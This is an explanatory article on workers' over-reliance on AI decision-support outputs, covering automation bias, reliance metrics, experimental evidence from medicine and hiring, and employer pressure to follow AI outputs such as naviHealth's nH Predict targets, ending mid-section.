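# Over-reliance on AI decision support at work, and when employer pressure to defer becomes coercive

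## What does over-reliance on AI advice at work mean?

Over-reliance on AI advice means relying on an AI system's recommendations more than the system's reliability and the other available evidence justify. At work, this happens mainly with AI decision-support systems, which give a prediction, score or recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. For example, a nurse sees a sepsis warning beside a patient's chart, a recruiter sees a ranking of applicants, or a loan officer sees a risk score. The warning, ranking or score in a given case is the system's *output*. Some employees follow a wrong output because they trust the system too much or do not check the output. Others see that the output is wrong but follow it because their employer rewards agreement with the system or penalises departures from it. Such pressure may be ordinary management, or it may amount to coercion, which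 is roughly getting someone to act by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative, though philosophers dispute the exact conditions.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) describes decision support as a process in which a system makes a recommendation about a case, perhaps with an explanation, and a person then makes the final decision based on the case and the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on such decisions and found that researchers expect the person to stay in control and answer for the result. Decision support differs from full automation, where the output takes effect without anyone deciding the case, as when a bank's software blocks a card payment. It also differs from software that manages workers by setting their shifts, routes or performance ratings. In practice, these boundaries blur. A claims reviewer who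 has forty seconds per file, and whose manager counts every departure from the recommendation, decides the claims only formally.

### Using an output and following it

An employer that requires staff to consult a system has imposed a mandate to use. A caseworker under this mandate must look at the risk score but may disagree with it. A mandate to follow requires the decision to match the output. An employer can impose a mandate to follow without writing it down, for instance by setting an agreement target, a performance measure that rewards staff for staying close to the output. Making every override (a decision that departs from the output) slow and risky for the person who makes it can have the same effect.

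Compliance means acting on an AI system's output, whatever one believes about it. Epistemic deference concerns belief, and *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes it as treating another agent's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of where it comes from. An employee can comply without deferring, as two cases cited in the paper show. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many did not think that tools such as COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, predicted behaviour particularly well, but they preferred to use them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Physicians who want to prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risks from prescription drugs, may be flagged as "overprescribers", which puts their reputation and even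 their licence at stake. The paper calls this deference too, of a kind that institutions produce. The word fits badly with the paper's own definition, because a judge who thinks poorly of a score but uses it anyway is complying without treating it as more credible than her own view.

Trust also differs from reliance. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behavior. A client may distrust a bank's adviser and still decide that following the advice is best. An employer who surveys staff about their trust in a new system therefore learns little about whether they rely on it well.

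### Too much reliance and too little

The common definition of over-reliance, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) put it in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, covers adopting a wrong output and delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. A programmer over-relies when she accepts suggested code with a security hole she knew enough to spot. They add that over-reliance is typically unintentional and grows out of misplaced trust or expectations. A claims reviewer who knows that a recommended denial is wrong, but signs it to protect his performance score, does not fit that description, although his decision looks the same in the records as an inattentive colleague's. A clearer display or a course on the system's limits may help the colleague avoid the error, but it would not help the reviewer, who already knows the denial is wrong.

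Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting outputs that one should have followed. In a 1997 typology that still influences the field, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" of automation and under-reliance "disuse". One source of disuse is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err then discount or override it, even where it demonstrably outperforms them. A nurse who ignores a correct warning because last week's was false can do as much harm as one who acts on a false warning.

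How much reliance is too much depends on whether one judges the outcome or the strategy. Most experimenters count accepting an output as over-reliance if the output proves wrong. Fok objects with the example of two loan applications that are identical in every recorded feature and receive the same advice from the system. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although no loan officer could have told them apart. Similarly, an unsure person who is right 60 per cent of the time acts sensibly by following a system that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, even on the rare occasion when the system fails.

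Fok instead calls reliance appropriate when the person follows the system if she can expect it to do better than she would, and doesn't follow it otherwise. She can base that expectation on the system's record alone or also on the details of the case. Experienced photographers leave automatic exposure on for most shots but override it in snow, because they know it is unreliable there. The definition at the start of this section is similar to Fok's, since it depends on the system's reliability and the evidence at hand. Many experiments classify reliance by outcome, which is easier to count, so some of the "over-reliance" they report will have been reasonable at the time.

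### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, despite accessible evidence against it. Much of the vocabulary comes from research on pilots. Mosier and colleagues wrote in 1998 that crews used automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and they distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. A pilot makes an error of commission when he shuts down an engine because an automated checklist wrongly identified it as the one on fire. He makes an error of omission when he misses a drift in altitude because no alarm sounded and he did not compare the altimeter with the flight plan. In a benefits office, stopping a payment because of a false fraud flag is an error of commission, and passing a plainly forged document because the software did not flag it is an error of omission.

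Psychologists have explained automation bias in two ways. One explanation is that people follow the system's advice to save themselves the effort of searching for information, which they can do without believing the system has any special authority. The other is that they trust the system more than its performance warrants. Jovchevski and colleagues draw on both explanations to divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form.

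In weak automation bias, a person does not check contrary evidence that is easy to find. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations invented by a language model. Their case fits the weak form, since a search for the citations would have exposed the error. In strong automation bias, the person is aware of the contrary evidence but follows the output anyway. As an example, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI assistance, and some gave up their own correct estimate for the system's wrong one. Jovchevski and colleagues associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with epistemic deference, which they criticise on moral grounds.

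The pathologists may have been unsure of themselves and found the system useful before. Giving way would then have been reasonable, and their case would not show that the strong form exists. Jovchevski and colleagues respond with the example of a loan officer who believes, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular but legitimate income is creditworthy. The system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its training data contain too few people with gig-economy incomes, yet follows the label and cites the system's good record. Low confidence does not excuse the officer, who had a specific reason to discount this output.

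The reply works for the loan officer but less well for the pathologists, whose decisions were again judged by outcome. A switch to the system's estimate counted as bias if it spoiled a correct answer and as useful consultation if it improved a wrong one. This classification cannot show that a pathologist had reason at the time to doubt the system. There is also little evidence on whether people who make such errors give the contrary information too little weight or look at it but barely take it in.

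An employee who sees evidence against the AI's advice but follows it for fear of a bad appraisal would look to an observer just like someone with strong automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish the two by cause. Strong automation bias comes from trusting the system too much, whereas the judges and physicians in their examples were responding to their institutions.

Jovchevski and colleagues also restrict what counts as accessible evidence. A person with the expertise the role requires must be able, with their best effort, to recognise that the evidence contradicts the output. Evidence that is technically available but out of practical reach, because of the workload or the design of the system, does not count. A reviewer with two minutes for an eighty-page file may have the decisive page on her computer and no real chance of finding it. If she approves a wrong output, her error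 is not automation bias. The same condition is applied to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to list potential targets. Analysts reportedly spent only seconds on some approvals. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that, to the extent that analysts had no time to verify, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias. In such a case it is the organisation that over-relies, by building a process around outputs that nobody can check.

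### A worked example

Suppose a caseworker decides 100 yes/no claims. For each claim, she records her own judgement, sees the AI system's output, and then makes the final decision. The system is right on 80 claims, and her own judgement is right on 70. She keeps her answer when the system agrees with it, and sometimes switches to the system's when it doesn't.

| Her first judgement | AI output | Final decision | Claims | Traditional label | Appropriateness label |
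|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Over-reliance | Not counted |

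The final decision was right in 58 + 16 + 3 = 77 claims, seven more than she would have managed alone. Yet in 9 of the 12 claims where she was right and the system was wrong, she gave up the right answer. She over-relied on the system but still got better results because following it corrected 16 of her wrong answers, more than the 9 right answers she lost.

The labels in the last two columns come from rival conventions, and Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each. (The remaining two used a third scheme, which sorts cases by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed.) On the traditional view, every acceptance of a wrong output is over-reliance, which makes 17 cases out of 20. Schemmer and colleagues, who introduced the appropriateness view, leave out the claims in which the output merely confirmed what the person already thought, since nobody can tell whether she was then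 relying on the system or on herself. That leaves 9 cases out of 12. They measure reliance with two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases, among those in which the person was at first wrong and the advice right, in which she switched to the right answer. Here it is 16/22, or about 0.73.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases, among those in which the person was at first right and the advice wrong, in which she kept the right answer. Here it is 3/12, or 0.25.

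Each ratio runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect decision-maker would score 1 on both. When the caseworker disagreed with the system, she gave way in 73 per cent of the claims where it was right and 75 per cent of those where it was wrong, so she was not telling good advice from bad. The two ratios together show this, but the total of 77 does not. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases where a person and system together do better than either alone. The caseworker does not meet that standard, because she scored 77 with the system's help and the system alone scored 80.

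People also sometimes rely on AI too little. In their own experiment, the researchers asked online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. The group that saw advice without explanations scored about 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.72 on relative self-reliance, so it erred mainly by rejecting good advice.

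The caseworker could be said to rely on the system too little, because she does worse than it does alone, or too much, because when they disagree she makes more errors by accepting wrong outputs (9) than by rejecting right ones (6). Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published studies and proposed to resolve it with a rational benchmark. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the system when the two disagree. She over-relies if her level exceeds that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. The caseworker followed the system in 25 of 34 disagreements, so her reliance level is about 74 per cent.

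Whether that is too high depends on what the files contained. If nothing in them could have helped her tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones, the rational policy was to follow it in all 34 disagreements, since it was right in 22 of them. That would have scored 80, so she under-relied. If the files held enough to expose every error, the rational policy was to follow only the 22 correct outputs, a level of 65 per cent, and score 92. In that case she over-relied. A perfectly discerning person who also followed 25 outputs would have accepted the 22 right ones and 3 wrong ones, and scored 89. Of the 15 claims between her score of 77 and the possible 92, then, 3 were lost by following the system too often and 12 by following it in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

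All these calculations require a record of what the person thought before she saw the output. Experimenters usually collect one. An employer whose staff see the output first has no such record and can measure only how often the final decision matched the output, which in the example is 91 times in 100. The employer could not tell from that figure that she changed a right answer to a wrong one nine times. If the employer responded by requiring agreement in every case, correct decisions would rise from 77 to 80, but she would wrongly decide the three claims in which she now catches the system's mistake.

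## How often do professionals follow wrong AI advice?

Published figures range from about 7 per cent to about 80 per cent, partly because researchers divide by different totals. In the worked example, the caseworker gave up 9 right answers, which were 9 per cent of all her decisions but 75 per cent of the claims in which she was right and the system was wrong. In the experiments below, participants were free to reject the advice, and nobody rewarded them for agreeing with it.

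### Early experiments

When Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire in flight, 75 per cent of crews with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of crews with a paper checklist. Such emergencies are rare, so the result may not hold for routine decisions. Lyell and colleagues tested medical students on an everyday task, electronic prescribing. The students made more errors when the software gave wrong alerts than when they had no alerts, though they may rely on software more than practising doctors do. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of medical studies in which faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely.

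Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in mammography, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with a suggested rating beside each image. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but there was no real system. The figures compare ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, not ratings made with no suggestion, so part of the fall reflects the loss of useful help rather than harm from the wrong suggestion.

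### Trials with doctors

Rosbach and colleagues ran the tumour-cell experiment mentioned earlier. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, and just over half had more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires.

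Across the 560 assisted estimates, participants crossed that line towards the system's answer 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and giving up a correct judgement in 38. Those 38 reversals are 7 per cent of all assisted estimates, in line with the 6 to 11 per cent that an earlier review found in other medical specialties. But many of the 560 estimates gave no opportunity for this error, because the system was right or the participant had started out wrong. The rate must be higher than 7 per cent among cases in which the participant started out right and the system was wrong.

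Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists differ a good deal from one another on this task, and the same pathologist might estimate 22 per cent for an image and 27 per cent two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no group that made the second estimate unaided, so it cannot separate this ordinary variation from the system's influence. The system also helped on average. Without time pressure, the mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7.

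Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. One group received the model's unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

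Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These results cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole difference arose in the other three, the planted errors lowered scores there by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, so the drop among those who saw an error may have been larger.

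The trial was small and used invented cases. It also had no group without AI, so, like the mammography study, it cannot show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI. Wrong AI recommendations made accuracy significantly lower than that baseline, while correct ones raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold.

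People and machines often make the same mistakes, so it matters how often doctors make the same error without seeing the AI's advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8 per cent of cases where they could see the suggestion and 38.8 per cent of cases where they could not.

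The doctors agreed with the assistant's wrong advice 55.8 per cent of the time, but seeing the suggestion can explain at most 17 percentage points of that. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with no effect. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and one researcher is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Overall, the doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3 per cent without it.

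### Experiments outside the professions

Larger experiments have mostly recruited students or members of the public. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They gave participants seven short puzzles, each with a tempting answer that a little working shows to be wrong, and an optional chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting one on others. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a university laboratory, participants who had the chatbot opened it on about half of the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time.

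The 79.8 per cent figure leaves out puzzles on which participants did not ask the chatbot. Participants followed the chatbot on about 42 per cent of all the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer ready. Some would have given the same answer anyway, because people tend to reach it unaided. A group without AI solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, while those with a chatbot solved 31.5 per cent when it was faulty and 71.0 per cent when it was accurate. If an unopened chatbot did no harm, opening a faulty one lowered the chance of a right answer by about 27 percentage points, which is a large effect but far smaller than 79.8 per cent might suggest.

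The evidence also does not fully support the term "cognitive surrender." Shaw and Nave recorded whether participants opened the chat and what they answered, but not whether they thought about the chatbot's reply. The chatbot gave a short rationale with each answer, and some participants may have considered it and found it convincing.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people answer when they should admit ignorance. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they chose questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, that their language model nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first experiment, those without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6 per cent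 of the time. The result was similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in much workplace software. However, participants did not have to act on their answers, and a recruiter or claims reviewer often cannot decline to decide.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025) summarise their experiment on recruitment in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, written for the Brookings Institution. More than 500 people selected candidates for 16 occupations, some without AI and others with simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose majority-white groups of candidates 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with 49.3 per cent without AI. When the recommendations favoured non-white candidates, participants chose majority-non-white groups 90.7 per cent of the time.

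Wilson and Caliskan do not describe the participants as recruiters. Also, without AI, participants chose the two groups about equally often, which suggests that the applications gave little reason to prefer either. If so, the recommendation may have acted as a tie-breaker, and participants who followed it would not have been ignoring evidence against it. But if the system always breaks ties in favour of the same race, the result is still discriminatory, and a person looking at one application at a time may never see the pattern.

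### Saved effort or excess trust

The two explanations of automation bias, saved effort and excess trust, lead to different predictions. If people follow advice to avoid searching for evidence themselves, they should follow it less when they are paid well for right answers or already have the contrary evidence in front of them, even if their opinion of the system stays the same. If they follow it because they overrate the system, payment should change little, since they already think they are giving the best answer, but learning about the system's mistakes should change a lot. A good test would vary payment and information about the system's accuracy separately, and record whether each person looked at the contrary evidence before deciding.

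In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people online, about half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. When these participants opened a faulty chatbot, they rejected its advice 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent in the control group. They may have worked harder because of the money or learned from the feedback to trust the chatbot less.

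In one of their experiments, with 843 people, Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of payment alone by giving some participants ten cents for each right answer and taking away ten cents for each wrong one. Payment reduced the average number of requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and raised the share of right answers among people with AI from 11 to 16 per cent. Some of the reliance therefore came from a lack of care that a ten-cent incentive could correct. But even when paid, people with AI did worse than people without it, who got 27 or 28 per cent of answers right with or without payment.

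Trust probably accounts for much of the rest. Declining to answer would have taken less effort than consulting the AI, yet most participants consulted it. In another of the experiments, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 points when AI was available, which would be odd if people only wanted to finish quickly. Shaw and Nave also found that participants who scored higher on a scale of trust in AI were more likely to follow faulty advice. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to explain by effort alone.

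It is less clear that the trust was excessive. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have stopped saying "I don't know" because they were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not choose the questions, and someone who has found chatbots good at facts about films has reason to expect a right answer. Fok judges reliance by what a person could expect beforehand, and by that standard much of this reliance may have been appropriate. The puzzles are better evidence of over-reliance, because participants could have found the chatbot's mistake by working through the problem.

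People can also go wrong without saving effort or trusting the system very much, simply by splitting the difference. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20 per cent tumour cells, sees the system's estimate of 40 per cent and settles on 30. Her weight of advice is 0.5. If the true figure is 22 per cent, she has crossed to the wrong side of the 25 per cent threshold, even though she looked carefully at the image and gave the system's estimate no more weight than her own.

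Rosbach and colleagues found an average weight of 0.51, using a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1. They cite research suggesting that a weight of about half is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, although people typically move only about 30 per cent of the way towards another person's advice. The average weight was therefore not obviously too high. However, the pathologists also moved towards the system's estimates, though less strongly, when these were worse than their own. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this is mainly discrimination loss, a failure to separate good advice from bad well enough.

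An employer's best remedy depends on why staff follow wrong advice. If they don't check it because checking takes too much effort, they need more time and easier access to the evidence. A warning about the system's limits would help more if they trust it too much. Neither remedy would do much for someone who averages the system's advice with her own judgment, unless she can tell in which cases the system is weak.

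### What moves the rate

The systems in these experiments mostly gave a specific answer that the person could adopt unchanged, such as a diagnosis, a percentage or a choice of candidates. A general warning that something in a file looks unusual would leave more of the judgement to the person. People are probably more likely to accept specific recommendations without questioning them, but none of the recent experiments compared these with vaguer ones.

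In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Khera and colleagues expected the time pressures on clinicians to make such errors worse. The experimental evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The pathologists abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 19 of 280 estimates, both with and without the countdown. Their errors were larger with the countdown, at an average of 27.8 points from the true percentage instead of 19.4, but this comparison rests on only 38 cases. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit did not make people follow faulty advice more often. They followed it on 72.3 per cent of the puzzles on which they opened the chat, against 74.6 per cent without the limit.

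The pathologists relied on the system more when they were short of time, with an average weight of advice of 0.54, compared with 0.48 without time pressure. This was not necessarily a mistake, because their unaided estimates also got worse under time pressure, which gave them reason to rely more on advice. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown poorly imitates a heavy caseload. A claims reviewer with 200 files to finish may be affected more by hours of fatigue than by the seconds available for each file. The difficulty of checking may matter more than the time limit, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when it is harder to independently check an output.

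Experience offers some protection. In the mammography study, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to rate an image correctly despite a wrong suggestion, but they still got more than half of these images wrong. Among the pathologists, the weight of advice fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience. Only two of the 28 had less than five years' experience, so this is weak evidence about beginners.

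The same independence can make experts miss good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Junior staff, who gain most from a good system, are therefore likely to be harmed most when it fails. An employer who looks only at average performance may overlook this risk.

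Pathologists who were surer of their unaided estimates relied on the system slightly less, but those who felt surer while using it relied on it more, perhaps because they took its agreement as confirmation. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong. In their third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and the ratings did not differ significantly between puzzles with accurate and faulty advice. People were still somewhat more likely to be right when they felt surer, but a manager who asked staff to double-check only the decisions they felt unsure about would miss many of the errors the system had introduced.

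### From the laboratory to the workplace

Professionals could follow wrong AI advice more or less often at work than participants did in any of these studies. They know more than most experimental participants, and their wrong decisions can hurt a real patient or applicant. They may also have colleagues to consult and may have to answer for their mistakes, which can change how carefully people check. But they use the same system for months, get tired and often never learn whether a decision was right. Rosbach and colleagues note that their participants may have worked less diligently than in routine practice, and that the display lacked clinical information pathologists normally have.

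Most of the recent language-model trials also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the experiments by Qazi and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave, the researchers decided how often the advice was wrong, so a newer model would not necessarily have changed the results, though it might have made the errors more persuasive. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians, again planted errors in three of six cases. It tested a remedy and gave both groups the flawed advice, so it does not show how much harm the errors did.

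The most important difference between these studies and a workplace is how often the system is wrong. The suggestions in the mammography study were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images, half of the cases given to the physicians in Pakistan contained errors, and the model got almost every film question wrong. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but few employers would keep a system that failed half the time. Estimating the harm in a workplace requires multiplying the share of outputs that are wrong, the share of those cases in which the employee would have been right alone, and the share of those in which she follows the system instead.

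None of these experiments was designed to compare a system that errs often with one that errs rarely. Both explanations of automation bias suggest that people would follow a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A long run of correct outputs builds trust and makes each check less likely to find anything. Feedback on individual decisions, which was part of the treatment that helped Shaw and Nave's participants, would seldom give employees a reason to doubt the system. The following invented figures for 10,000 claims show what would happen if staff followed a larger share of errors as the system improved.

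| System's error rate | Share of wrong outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 70% | 350 | 150 |
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 10 |

The rate of automation bias rises with each row, but the number of wrong decisions that staff let through falls from 1,000 to 90. Claimants can therefore get better service even as automation bias rises. But the human check also contributes less in each row. In the last row, staff catch ten errors in 10,000 claims, and if they also wrongly rejected just 1 per cent of the 9,900 correct outputs, they would introduce 99 new errors. An employer who described these reviewers as the safeguard against the system's mistakes would be badly overstating what they do.

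The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, though they were often right on the others. If improvement generally removes the obvious errors first, staff will be left with the ones they're least able to recognise, and their success at catching an older system's errors will be a poor guide to how well they catch a newer one's.

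The same problem of comparison arises when an employer starts to reward agreement with the system. Suppose staff in a benefits office then follow 90 per cent of the system's wrong outputs. The gap between that figure and the 79.8 per cent in Shaw and Nave's laboratory could not be attributed to the employer's pressure, because the tasks, people, errors and denominators all differ. Measuring the effect of pressure would require comparing similar staff on similar cases, with and without it.

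## How do employers press staff to follow AI advice?

Employers that don't openly require staff to follow AI advice still have many ways to make overriding it slower, more visible or riskier than agreeing. Employees stand to lose the least from defaults and the most from dismissal, though a mild method may change more decisions than a severe one.

### From defaults to dismissal

The mildest way to press staff is to make the AI's recommendation the default. For example, the software may fill in the recommendation in advance, so that a benefits caseworker can accept it by clicking "confirm" but has to change the entry if she disagrees. Nobody penalises her for changing it, but when she is busy, the extra effort may be enough to make her let a doubtful recommendation stand.

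An employer may also require a written reason for every override and none for agreement. If a file normally takes six minutes and a written reason takes four, a caseworker who overrides ten recommendations in a day loses the time for almost seven other files. The written reason also puts her name on the decision, so a manager can easily find the override if it turns out to be wrong, whereas a wrong decision that matched the recommendation looks like everybody else's. This creates a *blame asymmetry*, in which a wrong override harms the employee more than wrongly following the advice. Written reasons can also help the employer see where the system fails.

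When overriding the AI requires a supervisor's approval, an employee who disagrees with its advice has to persuade someone who may also write her appraisal, and then wait for an answer. Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, works partly in this way. Staff who take reports of abuse and neglect see a score that predicts whether the child will later enter foster care. If the score is high enough, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. The rule guards against missing a child in danger but leads to some unnecessary investigations.

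A time quota can press staff to follow AI advice without mentioning the AI system. Suppose a claims reviewer must close 96 files in an eight-hour day, and that accepting an output takes her three minutes while checking it properly takes fifteen. She has time to check only 16 files and must accept the output on the other 80, even though her employer could truthfully tell a regulator that she is free to override any output.

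Monitoring lets managers see how often each employee overrides the system, and ranking lets employees see how they compare. The employee who overrides most often may expect awkward questions even if no rule forbids it. She may have the hardest cases or be the best at spotting errors, but the ranking alone would not show that.

An employer can use this record to set an agreement target, a standard for how closely staff decisions must match the system's output. It can count the decisions that match, or it can compare totals, such as the days of care staff approved and the days the system predicted. A target based on totals lets staff depart from the output in individual cases, provided the departures roughly cancel out.

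The remaining methods penalize staff who miss the standard. A recruiter whose bonus depends on how often she agrees with the AI can lose money by overriding it. Discipline can begin with retraining, which treats the disagreement as a gap in her skills, and go on to warnings and a formal performance plan. Dismissal takes away her income and may make it harder to find similar work. Colleagues who know why she was dismissed can feel threatened too, even if they have never missed a target.

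### What nH Predict estimates and who decides

One of the best-documented cases concerns naviHealth, an American company that manages nursing-home stays for health insurers. Its clients sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest seller of these plans, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated the company in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of whom asked for anonymity. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces their series.

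NaviHealth's system, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of about six million earlier patients to estimate her recovery, therapy needs and length of stay. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned the company, nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days for an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

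The estimate describes how long similar patients stayed, not how long this patient needs to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that stays also depend on family support, access to the home and ability to pay. If earlier patients left because their money ran out, the predictions reflect those early departures. An average also fits the sickest patients badly. NaviHealth had published no study of how well the predictions performed, so its staff had little public evidence for deciding when to trust them.

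UnitedHealth Group described the division of labour in its court filing *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which it supported with sworn statements from managers. About 1,500 care coordinators (STAT calls them case managers), mostly nurses and therapists, review continuing stays. They may approve more care but may not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that Medicare's criteria cover a longer stay, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and the only staff who can refuse payment. According to UnitedHealth, the directors apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and do not rely on nH Predict. The coordinators use nH Predict to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review a case, but they set the review dates by their own clinical judgement.

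STAT's sources described coordinators as having less freedom. STAT reported that NaviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date predicted, and three former coordinators said that most of their requests for longer stays failed. It is unclear why coordinators had to request extra days if they could approve them themselves. Their formal power to approve may have been narrower in practice, or they may have asked only when the criteria left room for doubt.

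UnitedHealth also argued in court that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant, since coordinators do not deny care. But the measures are relevant if the question is how the prediction affected patients. Suppose a coordinator believes a patient qualifies for five more days, but refers the case to the medical director because approving it would hurt her figures. The director might then refuse payment without looking at the prediction, yet the prediction would still have affected the outcome by determining which cases reached him.

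### The 3 per cent and 1 per cent targets

In 2022, according to confidential documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the days that nH Predict projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 per cent. The measure works on totals:

variance = (actual days − predicted days) / predicted days

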